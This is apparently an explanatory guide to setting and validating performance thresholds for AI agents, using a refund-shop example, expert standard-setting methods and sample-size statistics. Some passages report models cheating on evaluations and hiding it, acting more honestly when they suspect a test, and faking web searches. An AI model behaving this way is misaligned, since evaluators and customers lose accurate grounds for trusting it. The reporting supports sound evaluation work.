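The formula allows one person's gain to offset another's loss. Agent B in the table above passes even though it wrongly refuses 500 refunds a month, because the shop loses only $14 on each. If each wrong refusal also costs the customer $40, and the shop counts that loss as its own, agent B's failures cost $4.12 per request. The affordable amount rises from $3 to $3.48, because staff wrongly refuse some refunds too, but agent B's failures now cost more than that, so it fails.

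Organisations have little incentive to count such losses. The medical estimate by Zellinger and Thomson includes only errors that lead to a lawsuit, so it omits harm to patients who never sue. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, observe that agent providers often disclaim liability for damages, which leaves users with uncompensated losses. They propose insurance, with the premium counted as a cost of automation, but the premium would reflect only losses that someone can claim.

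In other cases the organisation gains from the harm. One test in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) instructs a support agent never to tell customers that their refund was denied, and to say that the finance department has the request. An agent that obeys may help the company avoid an argument, but it deceives the customer. The shop's claim already requires a correct explanation, so this reply would count as a failure however little it cost the shop.

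Harm can also fall mostly on one group. *MemEvoBench* (2026) includes a scenario where an assistant proposes automatically declining certain refund requests from accounts that return more than 15% of their orders. Suppose these customers send 400 of a shop's 10,000 requests, and the agent mishandles half of them but only 1% of the rest. Its overall success rate is 97.04%, so it meets the 97% requirement. It would fail if each group had a separate minimum of, say, 95%.

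To use group limits, the shop has to know which groups to check, and a small group may send too few requests for a reliable measurement. The limits also do not settle whether it is fair to impose any extra risk on customers who gain nothing from lower wages and were never asked.

### The objection that precise numbers mislead

A calculated threshold of 95% can look more objective than the guesses behind it, and it is easy to manipulate. If an agent succeeds in 93% of tests, the shop can make it pass by lowering the estimated loss from $54 to just under $30, and few managers would notice the change in a spreadsheet.

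The shop can reduce this risk by setting its estimates before it sees any test results, publishing them with their ranges, and having someone who does not profit from the deployment review them. It should also avoid decimals that the estimates cannot support. Everyone involved could still share a wrong assumption, such as that customers who do not complain have lost nothing. But critics can use evidence about actual losses to challenge an estimate of $54, which they could not do if the shop published only a requirement of 95%.

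## Setting a threshold by expert panel

Licensing boards ask panels of experts what level of performance is good enough, then turn the answers into a passing score. They rarely can put a price on failures, as the refund shop could for most of its own, because nobody has a reliable figure for the harm that a barely competent lawyer or nurse will do over a career. An organisation could use the same method for an agent when its cost estimates are weak.

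In *Practice-Based Standard Setting*, Kane (2002), then research director of the US National Conference of Bar Examiners, distinguishes a performance standard from a passing score. The performance standard describes the required competence in words, and the passing score is the point on the test's scale meant to match it. For example, people may agree that a lifeguard must be able to swim out and bring back an unconscious person, but disagree about how far the swim should be, how long it may take and how much the person should weigh.

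### Predicting a borderline candidate's answers

In the Angoff method, each judge imagines a candidate who is only just competent and estimates the probability that this candidate would get each item right. *Determining intra-standard-setter inconsistency in the Angoff method* explains that judges who find this hard can instead picture 100 such candidates and estimate how many would get the item right. The passing score is the sum of the judges' average estimates for each item.

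Suppose the refund shop tests newly trained staff on five written cases. Three supervisors estimate how many of 100 barely competent clerks would decide each case correctly:

| Case | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unopened goods, returned in time | 95 | 90 | 100 | 95 |
| Damaged goods, with a photo | 80 | 85 | 75 | 80 |
| Late return covered by a holiday extension | 60 | 70 | 50 | 60 |
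| One item from a discounted bundle | 50 | 65 | 35 | 50 |
| Customer who fails the identity check and pleads | 70 | 90 | 65 | 75 |
| **Sum** | 355 | 400 | 325 | 360 |

Dividing the averages by 100 and adding them gives 3.6 correct cases out of 5, or 72%, so a clerk needs four correct cases to pass. On a test of 100 similar cases, Judge C alone would have set the passing score at 65, and Judge B alone would have set it at 80.

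This 72% is compatible with the 97% that the shop requires of its agent, because an Angoff score depends on how hard the test is. This test consists mostly of awkward cases, while the 97% applies to the ordinary mix of requests. If the shop replaced the bundle case with a second case about unopened goods, the same estimates would give a score of 81%, even though the clerks would need no more skill.

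The bookmark method needs results from earlier candidates, which testers use to order the items from easiest to hardest. Each judge then marks the point at which a borderline candidate would start to get items wrong. If the table's averages gave the true order, a judge who expected a borderline candidate to start failing at the holiday extension would place the bookmark after the identity check, the third-easiest case.

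### Judging real performances

Two other methods begin with work that candidates have done. In the borderline-group method, experts pick the candidates whose work just meets the standard, and the passing score is the median of those candidates' test scores. If five borderline clerks score 64, 68, 71, 75 and 82, the passing score is 71.

In the contrasting-groups method, experts sort candidates into those who clearly meet the standard and those who do not, then choose the score that best separates the groups. Suppose the unacceptable clerks scored 52, 60, 66 and 74, and the acceptable ones 70, 78, 83 and 90. A passing score of 70 passes one unacceptable clerk, while 75 fails one acceptable clerk. Since each makes one error, the shop has to decide which error is worse.

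Kane prefers methods of this second type for licensing, because experts have experience judging how people work but little experience predicting answers to test questions. MacDougall (2015), in *Variation in assessment and standard setting practices across UK undergraduate medicine*, found that medical schools used the Angoff method alone for 15 of 26 multiple-choice finals, but a borderline method alone for 21 of 27 practical exams.

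### How far panels and methods disagree

Two similar panels can set very different thresholds. *Standard setting for dental knowledge tests* (Ho, Abu Kassim and colleagues, 2025) compared two panels of six dental lecturers, matched for experience and specialism, who applied the Angoff method to the same 20 multiple-choice questions. One panel set the pass mark at 49% and the other at 66%, so a student with 12 correct answers would pass under the first and fail under the second. Judges within each panel agreed well with one another, so the usual check of agreement did not reveal the problem. The panels were closer on ten short-answer questions, at 52% and 57%.

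MacDougall describes an earlier study in which five UK medical schools used the Angoff method on the same practical exam. Their pass marks differed so much that a student could have failed at one school and passed at another. A follow-up study found that borderline methods might not solve the problem.

Larger panels appear to set more stable passing scores. Ho and colleagues cite research on nine licensing tests for teachers, in which pairs of independent panels, each with 14 to 23 judges, set almost the same scores. A big panel helps because individual judges differ widely. In *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education* (Kassab, Shadan and colleagues, 2026), ten lecturers rated the same 120 questions, and the passing scores from their individual ratings ranged from 59% to 81%.

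The choice of method matters too, even with the same judges. Park, Ahn and colleagues (2018), in *Comparison of standard-setting methods for the Korean Radiological Technologist Licensing Examination*, had six professors set a passing score for 250 items in four ways:

| Method | What the judges do | Passing score |
|---|---|---|
| Angoff | Estimate a borderline candidate's chance on each item | 71.3 |
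| Bookmark | Mark a point in a list ordered by difficulty | 64.5 |
| Ebel | Sort items by difficulty and relevance, then estimate success for each category | 62.2 |
| Hofstee | State the lowest and highest acceptable passing scores and failure rates | 62.0 |

The professors' answers under the Hofstee method implied that any passing score between 52.8 and 70 was acceptable. The passing score they set with the Angoff method was above that range.

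Further rounds of voting bring judges closer to agreement, but not necessarily for good reasons. *Possibility of independent use of the yes/no Angoff and Hofstee methods* (Kim, Kang and Park, 2022) describes 14 doctors who spent 800 minutes on the 320 questions of Korea's medical licensing exam. Over five rounds, their passing score fell from 67.8% to 61.9%, which raised the pass rate from 88.2% to 95.1%, or about 230 more of the 3,305 candidates. From the second round on, the doctors could see how many candidates would pass, so they may have been converging on a pass rate they found comfortable rather than on a clearer idea of a competent doctor.

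Discussion alone may change the passing score very little. *Insights into the Angoff method* simulated a second round in which judges could influence each other but received no new information, and the effect was negligible. New information affects judges more. Ho and colleagues cite an experiment in which judges revised their estimates after seeing data on candidates' performance, even when the researchers had manipulated the data.

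A gap of 16 points between panels would make the method useless for the refund agent, because the shop's cost calculation put the requirement between 92% and 97%, even though the loss per failure was uncertain. Panels might disagree less about a test on which most scores are close to 100%, but the shop would have to convene two panels to check.

### What makes a passing score defensible

In 1978 the researcher Gene Glass objected that all such standards are arbitrary. Kane and Kane (2018), in *Standard Setting 101*, accept part of the objection. Passing scores do not exist until somebody sets them, so it makes no sense to ask whether one is accurate. The right question is whether it achieves its purpose at an acceptable cost. They suggest three kinds of evidence:

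- **Procedure:** whether the process was reasonable, thorough and transparent
- **Internal consistency:** whether results agree across tasks, judges and panels
- **External evidence:** whether the result fits with other methods, other studies and a general sense of what is reasonable

The dental panels followed good procedure, with training, written instructions and an impartial observer, but the passing scores they set for the multiple-choice test were not consistent enough. The Korean doctors' final passing score was within two points of the one they set using the Hofstee method. This agreement is weak external evidence because the same people produced both scores.

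Kane's examples show that a threshold is better justified when it is linked to the demands of the job. American courts threw out height and weight requirements for police and firefighters because employers had not shown that these had much to do with the work. A minimum aerobic capacity is easier to defend, because researchers have measured how much firefighting demands. A passing score in mathematics for leaving school has no such basis, because some pupils will need calculus and others only arithmetic. For an agent, the equivalent evidence is how agents with different scores perform in the field.

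Even good evidence usually supports a range of thresholds. Kane and Kane compare the problem to choosing the dose of a drug. A dose-response curve shows where the benefit rises and where it levels off, but someone still has to weigh side effects and costs to choose a dose between those points. The shop could use its cost calculation the same way and let a panel choose a threshold between 92% and 97%. Managers should still have the final say, since Kane treats the passing score as a policy decision that measurement specialists can inform but not make.

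### The barely acceptable agent

The Angoff method depends on how judges picture a borderline candidate, which is a weak point even when the candidates are people. *An inexpensive retrospective standard setting method based on item facilities* warns that assessors may have very different candidates in mind. *Reconsidering the Cut Score of Korean National Medical Licensing Examination* calls it practically impossible to estimate such a candidate's chance of answering each item correctly.

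A senior nurse has worked with many new nurses, and people's skills tend to come in a familiar order. Someone who can calculate a complicated dose can almost always calculate a simple one. Agents do not follow this order. They fail at long, repetitive computer work that most people can do, yet do well on exams that most people would fail. *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (Medical Economics, 2026) reports that top models can score about 92 on medical exams, while the best result on tasks drawn from real clinical text was 44.8%.

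Agents also differ in which tasks are hard for them. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 combinations of agent and model on 77 everyday tasks, such as planning a trip or choosing a product. GPT-5.6 Sol did best at looking things up, Claude Fable 5.1 did best at planning, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 tied for first on customised documents and tools. A judge who learned what "barely acceptable" work looks like from one of these agents could therefore misjudge another.

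This undermines the passing score itself, because an Angoff score lets success on one item make up for failure on another. An agent that decides the first four of the shop's cases correctly but always pays customers who fail the identity check would score 80% and pass. The risk is smaller with clerks, because one who has mastered the bundles will probably have learned to check identities as well. The problem is worse with the bookmark method, which relies on a single order of difficulty. Testers could order the items by agents' results instead of people's, but they would have to reorder them for each new model.

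A passing score set for people means little when an AI model reaches it. *Can AI Master Construction Management (CM)?* (2025) treats 70% on a certification exam as comparable to a minimally qualified human candidate. *Can We Trust AI to Govern AI?* (2025) compares models with the passing threshold of professional exams in privacy and AI governance. Both comparisons describe exam results fairly, but an examiner who passes a person assumes that the person can also do many simpler things the exam leaves out, and nobody can assume this of a model.

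In *Standard setting anchor statements*, Burr, Martin and colleagues (2021) argue for a variant in which judges rate how important it is to know the material in each item, not how difficult the item is for a certain group. Judges then don't have to imagine a candidate. Burr and colleagues tried this with 15 judges on two 100-question tests. This variant would suit agents better, because a supervisor can say that the identity check matters more than the bundle discount without knowing how agents fail.

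### Attempts with AI systems

Researchers have rarely tried to apply these methods to AI systems. No published study appears to have set a deployment threshold by having experts sort an agent's work into acceptable and unacceptable.

The closest example is a medical benchmark, *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), which cites the borderline-group and contrasting-groups methods as the model for its threshold. Doctors wrote answers to 285 cases, and other doctors checked each answer against 30 criteria. The answers met 10.19 criteria on average, so an AI model earns credit on a case only if its answer meets at least 10.

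This threshold is the average score of a reference group. Nobody judged which of the doctors' answers were good enough, a step that either method would require. The median answer met only 9 criteria, so at least half of the doctors' own answers would receive no credit. The criteria also count equally, so an answer can meet the threshold of 10 and still miss the criterion that matters most for safety. Zheng and colleagues state that their score is not a pass-or-fail rule for clinical deployment.

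In EverydayBench, an agent's work passes if its overall score is at least 85% and no part scores below 3 out of 5. Two people independently scored 72 parts, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.64. That counts as substantial only by the behavioural science labels that Caban rejects. Huang and colleagues chose the 85% themselves and tested how other values would change the results. They could instead have asked people who needed such work done whether they would accept each piece, and set the threshold from their answers.

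Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, ask whether GPT-4o's 85.7% on a set of medical questions means it is ready for patients. They recommend borrowing another method from human testing, the adaptive test, which chooses each question according to the model's earlier answers. Such a test can place a model on a scale more precisely, but someone still has to decide which point on the scale is high enough.

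Kassab and colleagues used five AI models as judges for the medical exam instead of candidates. The models' average Angoff score was 68.9%, almost the same as the lecturers' 69.1%, and their scores varied less than the lecturers' did. However, the models defined the borderline student differently. One based its scores on the year group's grades, and another only on the difficulty of the questions. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that they applied the standard correctly.

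### Rating whole recorded runs

Judges can rate what real agents did instead of imagining a barely acceptable agent. Kane (2002), in a second article that year, describes a method that would suit this. Judges rate each performance on a scale from 2 to 8, where 5 means the performance just meets the standard. A regression then relates the average ratings to the test scores, and the score that corresponds to a 5 becomes the passing score. Kane suggests 50 to 100 performances and reports acceptable results with 10 to 20 judges. Such studies usually take two to three days.

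The refund shop could use this to complete its deployment claim, which requires a "correct explanation" but does not specify how complete one must be. It could score the explanations in 80 recorded runs against a checklist, from 0 to 100, and have 12 experienced staff rate the same runs. Suppose the regression gives:

- rating = 0.5 + 0.06 × checklist score

A rating of 5 then corresponds to a checklist score of 75, and the shop would count any explanation that scores lower as a failure. The staff need to see the payments and database changes as well as the messages, since a polite, fluent reply may describe a refund the agent never paid. A run that breaks a rule, for example by paying the refund to another card, should fail whatever its rating.

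The runs that judges see affect the threshold they set. Kane warns that judges who see only poor work tend to set a low standard, so that somebody passes, while judges who see only the best work tend to set a high one. If the shop showed its panel only the leading agent's runs, the threshold would partly depend on that agent, much like a threshold tied to the best benchmark score. The shop should show the panel good and bad runs by several agents, along with cases that staff handled, without revealing who handled each.

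AI models could rate many more runs than people can, but they are unreliable close to a passing score. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined this with essays from ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam. For 56% of all essays, the harshest of the cheaper models gave a failing score when the reference score was a pass. After the researchers corrected its scores with 100 reference essays, it still gave the wrong pass or fail result for 26% of essays. A new model version can also score differently, so the shop would need to recalibrate an AI judge after every update.

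A panel that watches recorded runs can decide what counts as a success, but it is poorly suited to deciding how often the agent must succeed. To decide that, judges would have to rate each agent on a batch of runs instead of rating single runs. Kane considered three or four essays enough to judge a future lawyer, but an agent that succeeds in 97% of runs has a 54% chance of completing a batch of 20 without a failure. For an agent that succeeds in 99% of runs, the chance is 82%. Judges would often see a perfect batch from both agents and rate them the same, although one fails three times as often.

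## Checking that a test score predicts performance in use

The refund shop needs an agent that handles 97% of real requests correctly, but before deployment it can measure only how the agent does on a test. If real requests are harder than the test cases, a test score of 97% is not enough. If they are easier, the shop will reject agents it could have used by requiring 97% on the test. To validate a threshold, the shop has to compare agents' test scores with how often they later handled real requests correctly.

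Suppose the shop and several others like it have given 20 agents the same test, then tried them on real requests, with staff checking every result. Ten reached 97% on the real requests and ten did not. For each possible test threshold, the shop counts the unacceptable agents that would have passed and the acceptable ones that would have failed, and multiplies each count by the cost of that kind of error.

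The shop estimates that each percentage point of success is worth $6,000 a month. An agent that handles 92% of requests correctly is 3 points below the break-even rate, so it loses $18,000 a month, or $54,000 if the shop takes three months to notice. Rejecting an agent that would have reached 98% costs the shop $18,000 if it needs a month to find another.

| Test threshold | Unacceptable agents that pass | Acceptable agents that fail | Cost of errors |
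|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 6 | 0 | $324,000 |
| 94% | 4 | 1 | $234,000 |
| 96% | 1 | 3 | $108,000 |
| 98% | 0 | 7 | $126,000 |

The shop can plot both counts at each threshold and use their costs to choose the best one, which here is 96%. If the shop took ten months to notice a bad agent, that agent would cost $180,000 and 98% would be better.

The result is only rough because it comes from twenty agents. The costs of the 96% and 98% thresholds differ by $18,000, the cost of one rejected agent. The result also depends on about half of future candidates being acceptable, as in this group. If most were unacceptable, a higher threshold would be better.

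The shop can also compare single cases instead of whole agents by asking supervisors whether they accept the results that the automatic grader passed. One agent can supply hundreds of such cases. However, this tests only the grader and does not show whether the test requests resemble real ones.

### Why the data are scarce

Few organisations could fill in such a table. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners about 86 systems in production or pilot use. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no set of test tasks with expected results. They relied on user feedback, monitoring and live comparisons between versions, so they had outcomes but no test scores to compare them with. Of the 31 survey respondents who described their evaluation methods, 74% had people check the results, 52% used a language model as a judge and 42%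 used fixed rules, often in combination.

Most teams also restrict what their agents do alone. In the survey, 68% of the systems took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. Some teams give an agent read-only access to data, so it reports the cause of an outage and an engineer makes the repair. Results from such deployments reflect the work of both the agent and its reviewers, so a team can't tell how the agent would do alone unless it records what the reviewers changed.

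Two teams had a model rate its confidence in each result, sent the doubtful results to experts, and checked a random sample of the rest. The random sample is especially useful for validation because it can reveal errors nobody suspected. Pan and colleagues collected their data between April and November 2025, so their percentages may have changed since. They also found many of their participants through their own networks.

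A long list of deployed agents may provide little independent evidence, because many agents run on the same few models and share those models' weaknesses. The ten leading entries on SWE-bench Verified, for example, all failed the same 51 tasks. Twenty refund agents built on three models would give the shop much less evidence than twenty unrelated ones.

Agents also change while an organisation is collecting outcomes. *CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) tracked AI tools that comment on proposed code changes and found eight lasting shifts in performance across six tools. Five of the shifts matched updates that the vendors had announced. For one tool, 66% of the data came from an old version that scored 13 points lower than its replacement.

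Many failures leave no record. In the same study, more than half of the 518,000 code changes showed no human activity after the tool's review, so the developer may have rejected the advice or never read it. Other failures appear late. Pan and colleagues interviewed a team that builds an agent for insurance approvals and learns of the agent's mistakes only through financial losses or delays for patients.

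Evaluators cannot rely on an agent to report its own cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five sometimes broke the rules. According to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026), the models admitted wrongdoing less than half the time when asked.

### Passing the test and satisfying the user

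SWE-bench Verified offers a rare chance to compare a test with the human judgment it stands in for. A real project uses a patch only if a maintainer, a developer responsible for the project, agrees to merge it. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects reviewed 296 patches by AI agents. The patches covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and came from five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of the 296 patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests.

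The maintainers did not know who had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided every result by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%.

After this adjustment, acceptance averaged 24.2 points below the test score, and maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Some rejected patches were merely untidy or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke other code or did not fix the problem.

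METR assumed that maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the tests. The 31 failed patches covered 27 tasks, and maintainers accepted a patch for only one of those tasks. Tests may wrongly reject patches more often on the hardest tasks, where OpenAI's audit found many faulty tests.

The study shows that a 60% score does not mean an agent can resolve 60% of a project's issues to its maintainers' satisfaction. Agents may still be able to write acceptable patches, since they had one attempt and no feedback, while a human developer can usually revise. The newest model tested is also more than a year old. Acceptance appeared to rise more slowly than test scores, but the difference was no longer significant when METR included only models that were the leading ones when released.

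A software company would therefore do better to have its own developers review a sample of the agent's patches than to subtract 24 points from a current score. Including some patches written by colleagues would show how strict the reviewers are.

Whether a test predicts acceptance can also depend on the metric. Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues compared 11 code review tools by two standards. One was a list of 136 issues that experts had found in 50 code changes, and the other was whether developers acted on the tools' suggestions in real projects. They calculated two scores under each:

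- **Precision:** the share of a tool's suggestions that match a listed issue, or that developers acted on
- **F1:** a combination of precision and recall, where recall is the share of all relevant issues that the tool found

The tools' precision rankings agreed fairly well between the two standards, with a correlation of 0.69, but their F1 rankings did not (−0.05), because experts list every issue they find while developers fix the ones they care about. A buyer who set a minimum F1 on the expert test would therefore learn almost nothing about which tools have the best F1 in use. A minimum precision would be more informative, although with so few tools the true correlation for precision could be from 0.12 to 0.94. One of the researchers works for Greptile, whose tool is among those ranked.

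Users may also value things the test does not measure. *PersonaCodeBench* (2026) describes Copilot Arena, where developers chose between two code suggestions in their own editors. The resulting rankings differed from those in offline tests, and speed affected which suggestions developers accepted.

### Forecasts checked after release

OpenAI has compared forecasts of misbehaviour, though not of task success, with later outcomes. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. An automatic grader counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about a tool. After the new model's release, the researchers ran the same grader on its real conversations.

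Across 60 comparisons from three releases, most forecasts of a misbehaviour's rate were within a factor of 2 to 5 of the actual rate. In the 13 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts got the direction of the change right 12 times, while tests made of deliberately difficult prompts got it right 7 times.

For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that it would behave like its predecessor. One forecast, of how often a model would use its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for the answer, was 21 times too low. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2. They believe the main reason was that the software that generated the test replies differed from the live system.

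The refund shop could replay last month's requests to a new agent in the same way, if it can restore each order to its state when the request was made. This would be harder for outsiders because laboratories usually cannot share private conversations with them, as OpenAI acknowledges. When Williams and colleagues used a public collection of older chats instead, the forecasts were less accurate but still useful.

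### When the job has a different mix of tasks

Suppose the refund agent handles 99% of simple requests and 88% of complex ones correctly. Simple requests make up 70% of the test but only 40% of the real work:

- test score = 0.7 × 99% + 0.3 × 88% = 95.7%
- expected success on the job = 0.4 × 99% + 0.6 × 88% = 92.4%

With a threshold of 95%, the agent passes the test but falls short on the job, even though it handles each kind of request as well on the job as in the test. It would stay above 95% only if complex requests made up no more than about 36% of the total.

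The mix of simple and complex requests can also change which of two agents scores higher. A second agent that handles 96% of simple requests and 94% of complex ones would score slightly lower than the first agent on the test, at 95.4%, but higher on the job, at 94.8%.

The shop can weight the agent's score on each kind of request by that kind's share of recent work, then apply the threshold to the weighted average. It doesn't need to add a safety margin, but it should repeat the calculation for its hardest month, perhaps January, when customers return holiday gifts.

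Reweighting cannot make up for tasks that the test leaves out. The human-written patches in METR's sample changed about 17 lines on average, so the benchmark is weak evidence of performance on large changes. In code review, Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues found that F1 was almost 28 points lower for changes of at least 1,000 lines than for changes of up to 50 lines.

### Customers, wording and tools

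The same request can also be harder in real use than in the test. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 models playing τ-bench's simulated customer with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated customers gave more information at the start, objected less often when something went wrong, and tended to rate the agent more favourably.

These differences can also make an agent look worse than it is. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which studied people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, found that tests with simulated customers overestimated success on moderately difficult tasks but underestimated it on hard ones. Changing the model that played the customer moved the agent's success rate by up to 9 points. Agents also succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English than with speakers of Standard American English.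 A shop that tests only in standard English could miss such a difference, so its test should include messages from real customers.

Coding benchmarks have a similar weakness. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) notes that their task descriptions differ from developers' own requests, and that training a model to do well on one benchmark yields only limited gains on others.

The harness can affect a model's score as much as the customer does. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, ran models in the four harnesses that come with τ-bench. The choice of harness changed one model's score by up to 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1 and changed how the models ranked.

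The researchers' own benchmark shows how a harness can hide an agent's weaknesses. The agent must collect trade records from a service that sometimes fails or returns duplicates. The harness originally retried failed requests and removed duplicates itself. Two leading models scored 97.5 out of 100, and a script with no AI model scored 96.8. The researchers then left these steps to the models and graded the records against the correct ones. Claude Fable 5 scored 0.974 out of 1, while two open models scored zero.

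A harness that repairs faults is an advantage only if the shop also uses it in deployment. An average score can also hide how a model performs when tools misbehave. GPT-4o ranked fifth of eight models by average score but scored zero in its worst case, while Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, never scored below 0.787. The shop should test the exact harness it will use, with tools failing as often as they do in its logs, and look at the worst runs as well as the average.

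### Models that suspect a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) warned that several properties that help people oversee models are weakening. One finding, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), is that in 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being tested.

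That figure measures how often the model thought about being tested, not how much this changed its behaviour, which can get better or worse as a result. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that offered an illegitimate shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt added that the task was part of a benchmark. This was a few days' work on a single task, but it suggests that a test could make this model look more honest than it is.

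A test can also understate performance in use, as OpenAI found when it compared six models' responses to warnings in a safety test and in similar real coding work (Hsu and Arnesen, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, 2026). All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The test cases only approximately matched the real ones.

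The models' success seems to have depended most on what they thought the test was for. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, and 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. In a separate experiment, telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the right or wrong purpose moved its success rate in opposite directions.

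A developer that reports only how often a model notices tests therefore leaves out what a buyer most needs to know, which is how noticing changes the model's behavior. Anthropic judged that awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company says little about how large these effects on behavior were or whether they made the model look safer.

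Tests built from real work are harder for a model to recognise as tests. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own runs. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from ordinary tests as tests, but only 5.1% of those from replayed conversations, about the same as the 5.4% for real conversations. This is another reason for the refund shop to use its own past requests. The shop must also keep the tools' replies consistent, because an order number that matches no order could reveal the test.

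### When a safety margin is enough

A safety margin raises the test threshold to allow for worse performance in use. It is reasonable when earlier, similar agents have all done worse in use than on the test, and by similar amounts. Suppose five versions of the refund agent each failed 1.4 to 2 times as often on real requests as on the test. To keep real failures to 3%, the shop would set the test threshold at 98.5%, because a 1.5% failure rate on the test could double in use.

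A ratio of failure rates works better here than a fixed number of points. If the shop expected success at work to be 4 points lower than on the test, it would have to require a test score of 101%. If the shortfall is large, the shop needs a better test or a narrower job for the agent.

A margin is little more than a guess when the shop does not know the size or direction of the difference, such as when the model may recognise the test, the agent serves a new group of customers, or the test does not measure a quality such as tone. A margin also cannot help when the test ranks agents in the wrong order, as F1 did for the code review tools, because a higher threshold would still select the wrong ones.

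In these cases the shop needs a trial on real requests, with staff approving each decision before it takes effect. Reviewers should apply the same definition of success as the test. Like the panel that rates recorded runs, they should also review some cases that colleagues handled, without being told which ones. If possible, the shop should include an agent that scored slightly below the threshold, so it can learn whether the threshold keeps out good agents.

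Failures that staff find can then become new test cases. OpenAI did this after incidents with a model that worked on long tasks, and found that improvements on the new tests carried over to safer behaviour in real use.

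## How much testing it takes to show that a threshold is met

An agent can reach a threshold on a test by luck. Suppose an agent handles 93% of refund requests correctly, which is below the shop's break-even rate of 95%. On a test of 100 requests, it has a 29% chance of scoring 95% or more.

The shop can guard against this with a lower confidence bound, which is the lowest true success rate compatible with the test results at a stated confidence. For 95% confidence, the bound is the true rate at which an agent would do at least this well only 5% of the time. The agent passes if the bound is at or above the threshold. An agent that succeeds in 96 of 100 cases has a lower bound of about 91%, so this test does not show that it meets a 95% threshold.

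Even a perfect score can be weak evidence that an agent meets a threshold if the test has few cases. An agent with true success rate p succeeds in 20 cases out of 20 with probability p²⁰. This probability is 0.05 when p = 0.05^(1/20), or 86.1%, so an agent that fails almost 14% of the time still has a 5% chance of a perfect score.

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) builds this into a test with three verdicts. An agent passes if its whole confidence interval is at or above the threshold and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. With a threshold of 85% and an observed rate of 90%, the lower end of the interval is about 79% after 50 runs and 83% after 100, so both results are inconclusive. After 200 runs it is just over 85%, and the agent passes. The paper uses two-sided 95% intervals, which are stricter than the one-sided bounds used here because they leave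 only about a 2.5% chance of error on each side.

### Tests that allow no failures

The shortest test requires the agent to succeed in every case. To show a rate of p with 95% confidence, the number of cases n must be large enough that an agent at exactly p would rarely get through:

- pⁿ ≤ 0.05
- n × ln(p) ≤ ln(0.05)
- n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(p)

The inequality turns round in the last line because ln(p) is negative.

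| Success rate to show | Cases needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 95% | 59 |
| 97% | 99 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

The number of test requests needed is approximately 3 divided by the permitted failure rate. For a 99.9% threshold, the shop would need nine days' worth of requests. For much lower permitted failure rates, testing alone is impractical.

These tests can be short because they reject most good agents. An agent that handles 97% of requests correctly has only a 17% chance (0.97⁵⁹) of completing 59 cases without a failure. Whatever the required success rate, an agent that fails half as often as permitted passes such a test about 22% of the time.

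### Giving a good agent a fair chance

A longer test can allow some failures and still keep bad agents out. Each test below gives an agent with a true rate of 95% at most a 5% chance of passing:

| Cases | Failures allowed | Chance of passing at a true rate of 97% | Chance of passing at a true rate of 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 17% | 55% |
| 124 | 2 | 28% | 87% |
| 311 | 9 | 54% | over 99% |
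| 630 | 22 | 80% | practically 100% |

The 630 comes from two conditions on the pass mark c. An observed success rate varies around the true rate p with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). An agent at 95% should score above c only 5% of the time, which puts c 1.645 standard errors above 95%. An agent at 97% should score above c 80% of the time, which puts c 0.842 standard errors below 97%:

- c = 0.95 + 1.645 × √(0.95 × 0.05 / n)
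- c = 0.97 − 0.842 × √(0.97 × 0.03 / n)

Setting the two equal and solving for n gives:

- √n = (1.645 × 0.218 + 0.842 × 0.171) / 0.02 ≈ 25.1
- n ≈ 630

With 22 failures allowed, the agent must score at least 96.5% on the test to show a true rate of 95%.

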